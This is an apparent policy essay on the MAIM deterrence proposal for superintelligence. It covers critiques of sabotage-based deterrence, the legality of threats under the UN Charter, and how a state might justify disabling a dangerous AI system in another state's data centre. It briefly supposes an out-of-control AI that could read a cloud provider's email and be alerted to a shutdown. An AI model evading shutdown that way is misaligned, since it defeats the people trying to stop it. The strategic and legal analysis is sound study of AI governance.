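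"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger them all. According to the paper, rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in its training and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, the paper argues, none would try to race ahead.

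*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures to make this arrangement more stable. Governments would agree on steps of escalation, discuss their red lines, and let others inspect their AI projects. They would also avoid protecting those projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. One suggested red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation without human help.

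MIRI objects that a foreign government can't monitor this red line well enough. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that a government would have to threaten sabotage to get them, and would need them to know when its threat applied.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, it notes, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If delay isn't enough to deter a rival, governments may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where violations are easier to see.

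Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable and the victim usually knows who fired it, but neither is true of dangerous AI development or an attack that uses AI. They also point out that a state can deter its rival from sabotage. China, for example, might decide to accept American dominance rather than risk nuclear war over a data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They add that vague red lines can still deter, since no rival has destroyed the American power grid even though none knows exactly how the United States would respond. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out sabotage, because the risk of losing the project deters states either way.

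Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a red line can be useful without being precise, but their argument about anonymous sabotage is weaker. They also want early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but if the saboteur is unknown, the rival could just as well attribute a failed training run to a software bug. If the rival does suspect sabotage but blames the wrong country, it could start a conflict with that country.

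Delaney has since estimated a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplied three probabilities: 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it would then sabotage American projects, and 60% that the United States would back down. The estimate is rough, particularly because he accepts that China's choice depends partly on what it expects the United States to do.

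Researchers at RAND have proposed less confrontational approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the United States and its AI industry harder to disrupt, which would reduce the fear of falling behind. Such resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

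In State A's case, State B isn't racing anyone and doesn't want the AI system. But if governments had been threatening each other's AI projects for years, State B would reasonably suspect that State A's talk of a dangerous system was an excuse to damage State B's AI industry.

### Are threats of sabotage lawful?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ (1996) said that a threat of force is unlawful if using that force would be. The Court didn't rule on nuclear deterrence in general.

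A threat to bomb a rival's data centre is lawful only if the bombing itself would be lawful. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. If they are right, the United States couldn't lawfully bomb a Chinese training centre in self-defence or threaten to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threatening sabotage is self-defence, because a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but it is a prediction about future law. The International Court of Justice left open whether a state could use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake, but even that exception would require a right of self-defence.

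Threatening sabotage that falls short of force doesn't breach Article 2(4), but it may still be coercive intervention. Corn and Jensen say that corrupting another state's AI data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate that state's actions. MAIM's threats are meant to make a rival change its AI policy, so publicly threatening sabotage could be harder to defend than carrying it out in secret, at least under the rule against intervention.

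This also creates a problem for MAIM's supporters, because a promise to bomb any data centre that crosses a stated line deters more clearly than a vague hint but is more obviously an unlawful threat.

### How State A could explain itself

State A's warning could itself be a threat of force. "Stop the system by 4:00 or we will bomb the building" is one, while "stop the system by 4:00 or we will delete its files" almost certainly isn't. State A should therefore say exactly what it will do and what it won't touch.

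*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open research questions what emergency channels governments could use and how they could show that a strike would be limited to data centres. A phone call from State A's foreign minister, with its embassy confirming the details, would probably do more in the first hour than a long legal document. The call would tell State B who was behind the strike and give it someone to question.

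The main drawback of a warning is that it might alert the AI system, especially if the system can read the cloud company's email. State A can reduce this risk by calling instead of emailing. If there is no time for an advance warning, it can call as its operators log in. State B might also refuse permission, and acting after a refusal would look more hostile than acting without asking.

Evidence would make the call more believable. State A could share server addresses, logs and digital fingerprints of the AI system's files, so that State B could check the machines itself. Sharing more might expose State A's intelligence methods or the software flaw it used to get in. Handing over the weights would prove that the system existed, but would also give State B a dangerous system that it might keep.

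Encrypting the files instead of deleting them would support State A's claim that it isn't trying to cause lasting damage. But someone with the key could restart the system, and State B's technicians may mistake the encryption for ransomware, because criminals also lock files and offer a key. A note on the servers wouldn't prove otherwise, since anyone could have written it, so State A should deliver the key through its embassy.

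A public legal explanation would let other governments judge State A's claim and would make a later denial less tempting. It would also embarrass State B by revealing that foreign operators had been inside its data centre, and its leaders might feel they had to respond. Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that State A's reason would do little to calm the public. State A should therefore explain itself privately first and agree with State B on when to publish, unless news of the operation is already out.

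Offering compensation gives State B something to show its voters and the data centre's customers. Compensation could cost State A a lot if the whole building went offline, because customers in 12 countries might file claims. State A's lawyers may also worry that paying looks like an admission of guilt, but State A can pay without admitting liability, as the United States did after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. An offer won't reassure anyone while the servers are still failing, but it may make it easier for State B to limit its response to a protest once it knows what happened.
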